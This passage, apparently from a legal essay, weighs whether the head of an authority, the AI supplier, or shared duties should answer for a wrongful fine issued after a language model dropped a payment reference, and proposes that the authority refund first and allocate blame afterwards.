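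A second proposal puts responsibility on the head of the authority, who approves the tool, sets caseloads and can stop its use. This suits faults that no official can see in a single file. It also continues the principle in *Carltona* that a minister answers to Parliament for what officials do in his name. Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making similarly assigns its duties to a senior official in charge of the programme. But the head of an authority does not always control its decisions. McDonald headed his agency and could not save the grants he wanted to keep. Caputo argues that outsiders must be able to identify who is responsible for an action as well as understand the reasons for it, and McDonald's signature identified the wrong person.

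Others would place more responsibility on the supplier, which knows how it trained the model and can correct a fault for every customer at once. An authority cannot easily detect that a language model drops payment references from long documents, while a supplier that tests its product should. The EU AI Act imposes many duties on providers for this reason. But the supplier did not fine the agent and usually has no contract with him. The EU's new product liability rules treat software as a product, but they cover injury, damaged property and lost data, not a wrongful fine. *Bridges* also makes it hard for an English authority to excuse its failure to check a tool by saying that the supplier withheld information. An authority can at least refuse to buy a tool unless the contract gives it the information it needs for testing.

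Shared duties match responsibility to control. The supplier answers for the model, the head for the conditions of use and the official for her judgement. This most accurately describes how an AI-assisted decision goes wrong, but, as Robodebt showed, each participant can argue that the fault lies in somebody else's share. The agent would be the worst placed to settle that argument, since other people hold all the evidence.

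Shared duties would be safer if the Authority answered to the agent for the whole decision and divided responsibility afterwards. He would only have to show that the fine was wrong or unlawful. The Authority would cancel it and return the £3,000, then use its records to find the cause. If the supplier's model had dropped the bank transfer from the summary, the Authority could claim under its contract. If officials had no time to open the bank records, the senior manager named as responsible for the tool would have to explain why. The official would face criticism only if she had the evidence and a fair chance to use it. Taxpayers would bear the cost of the refund in the meantime, and without a named manager the Authority could keep paying for the same mistake without anyone having to correct it.
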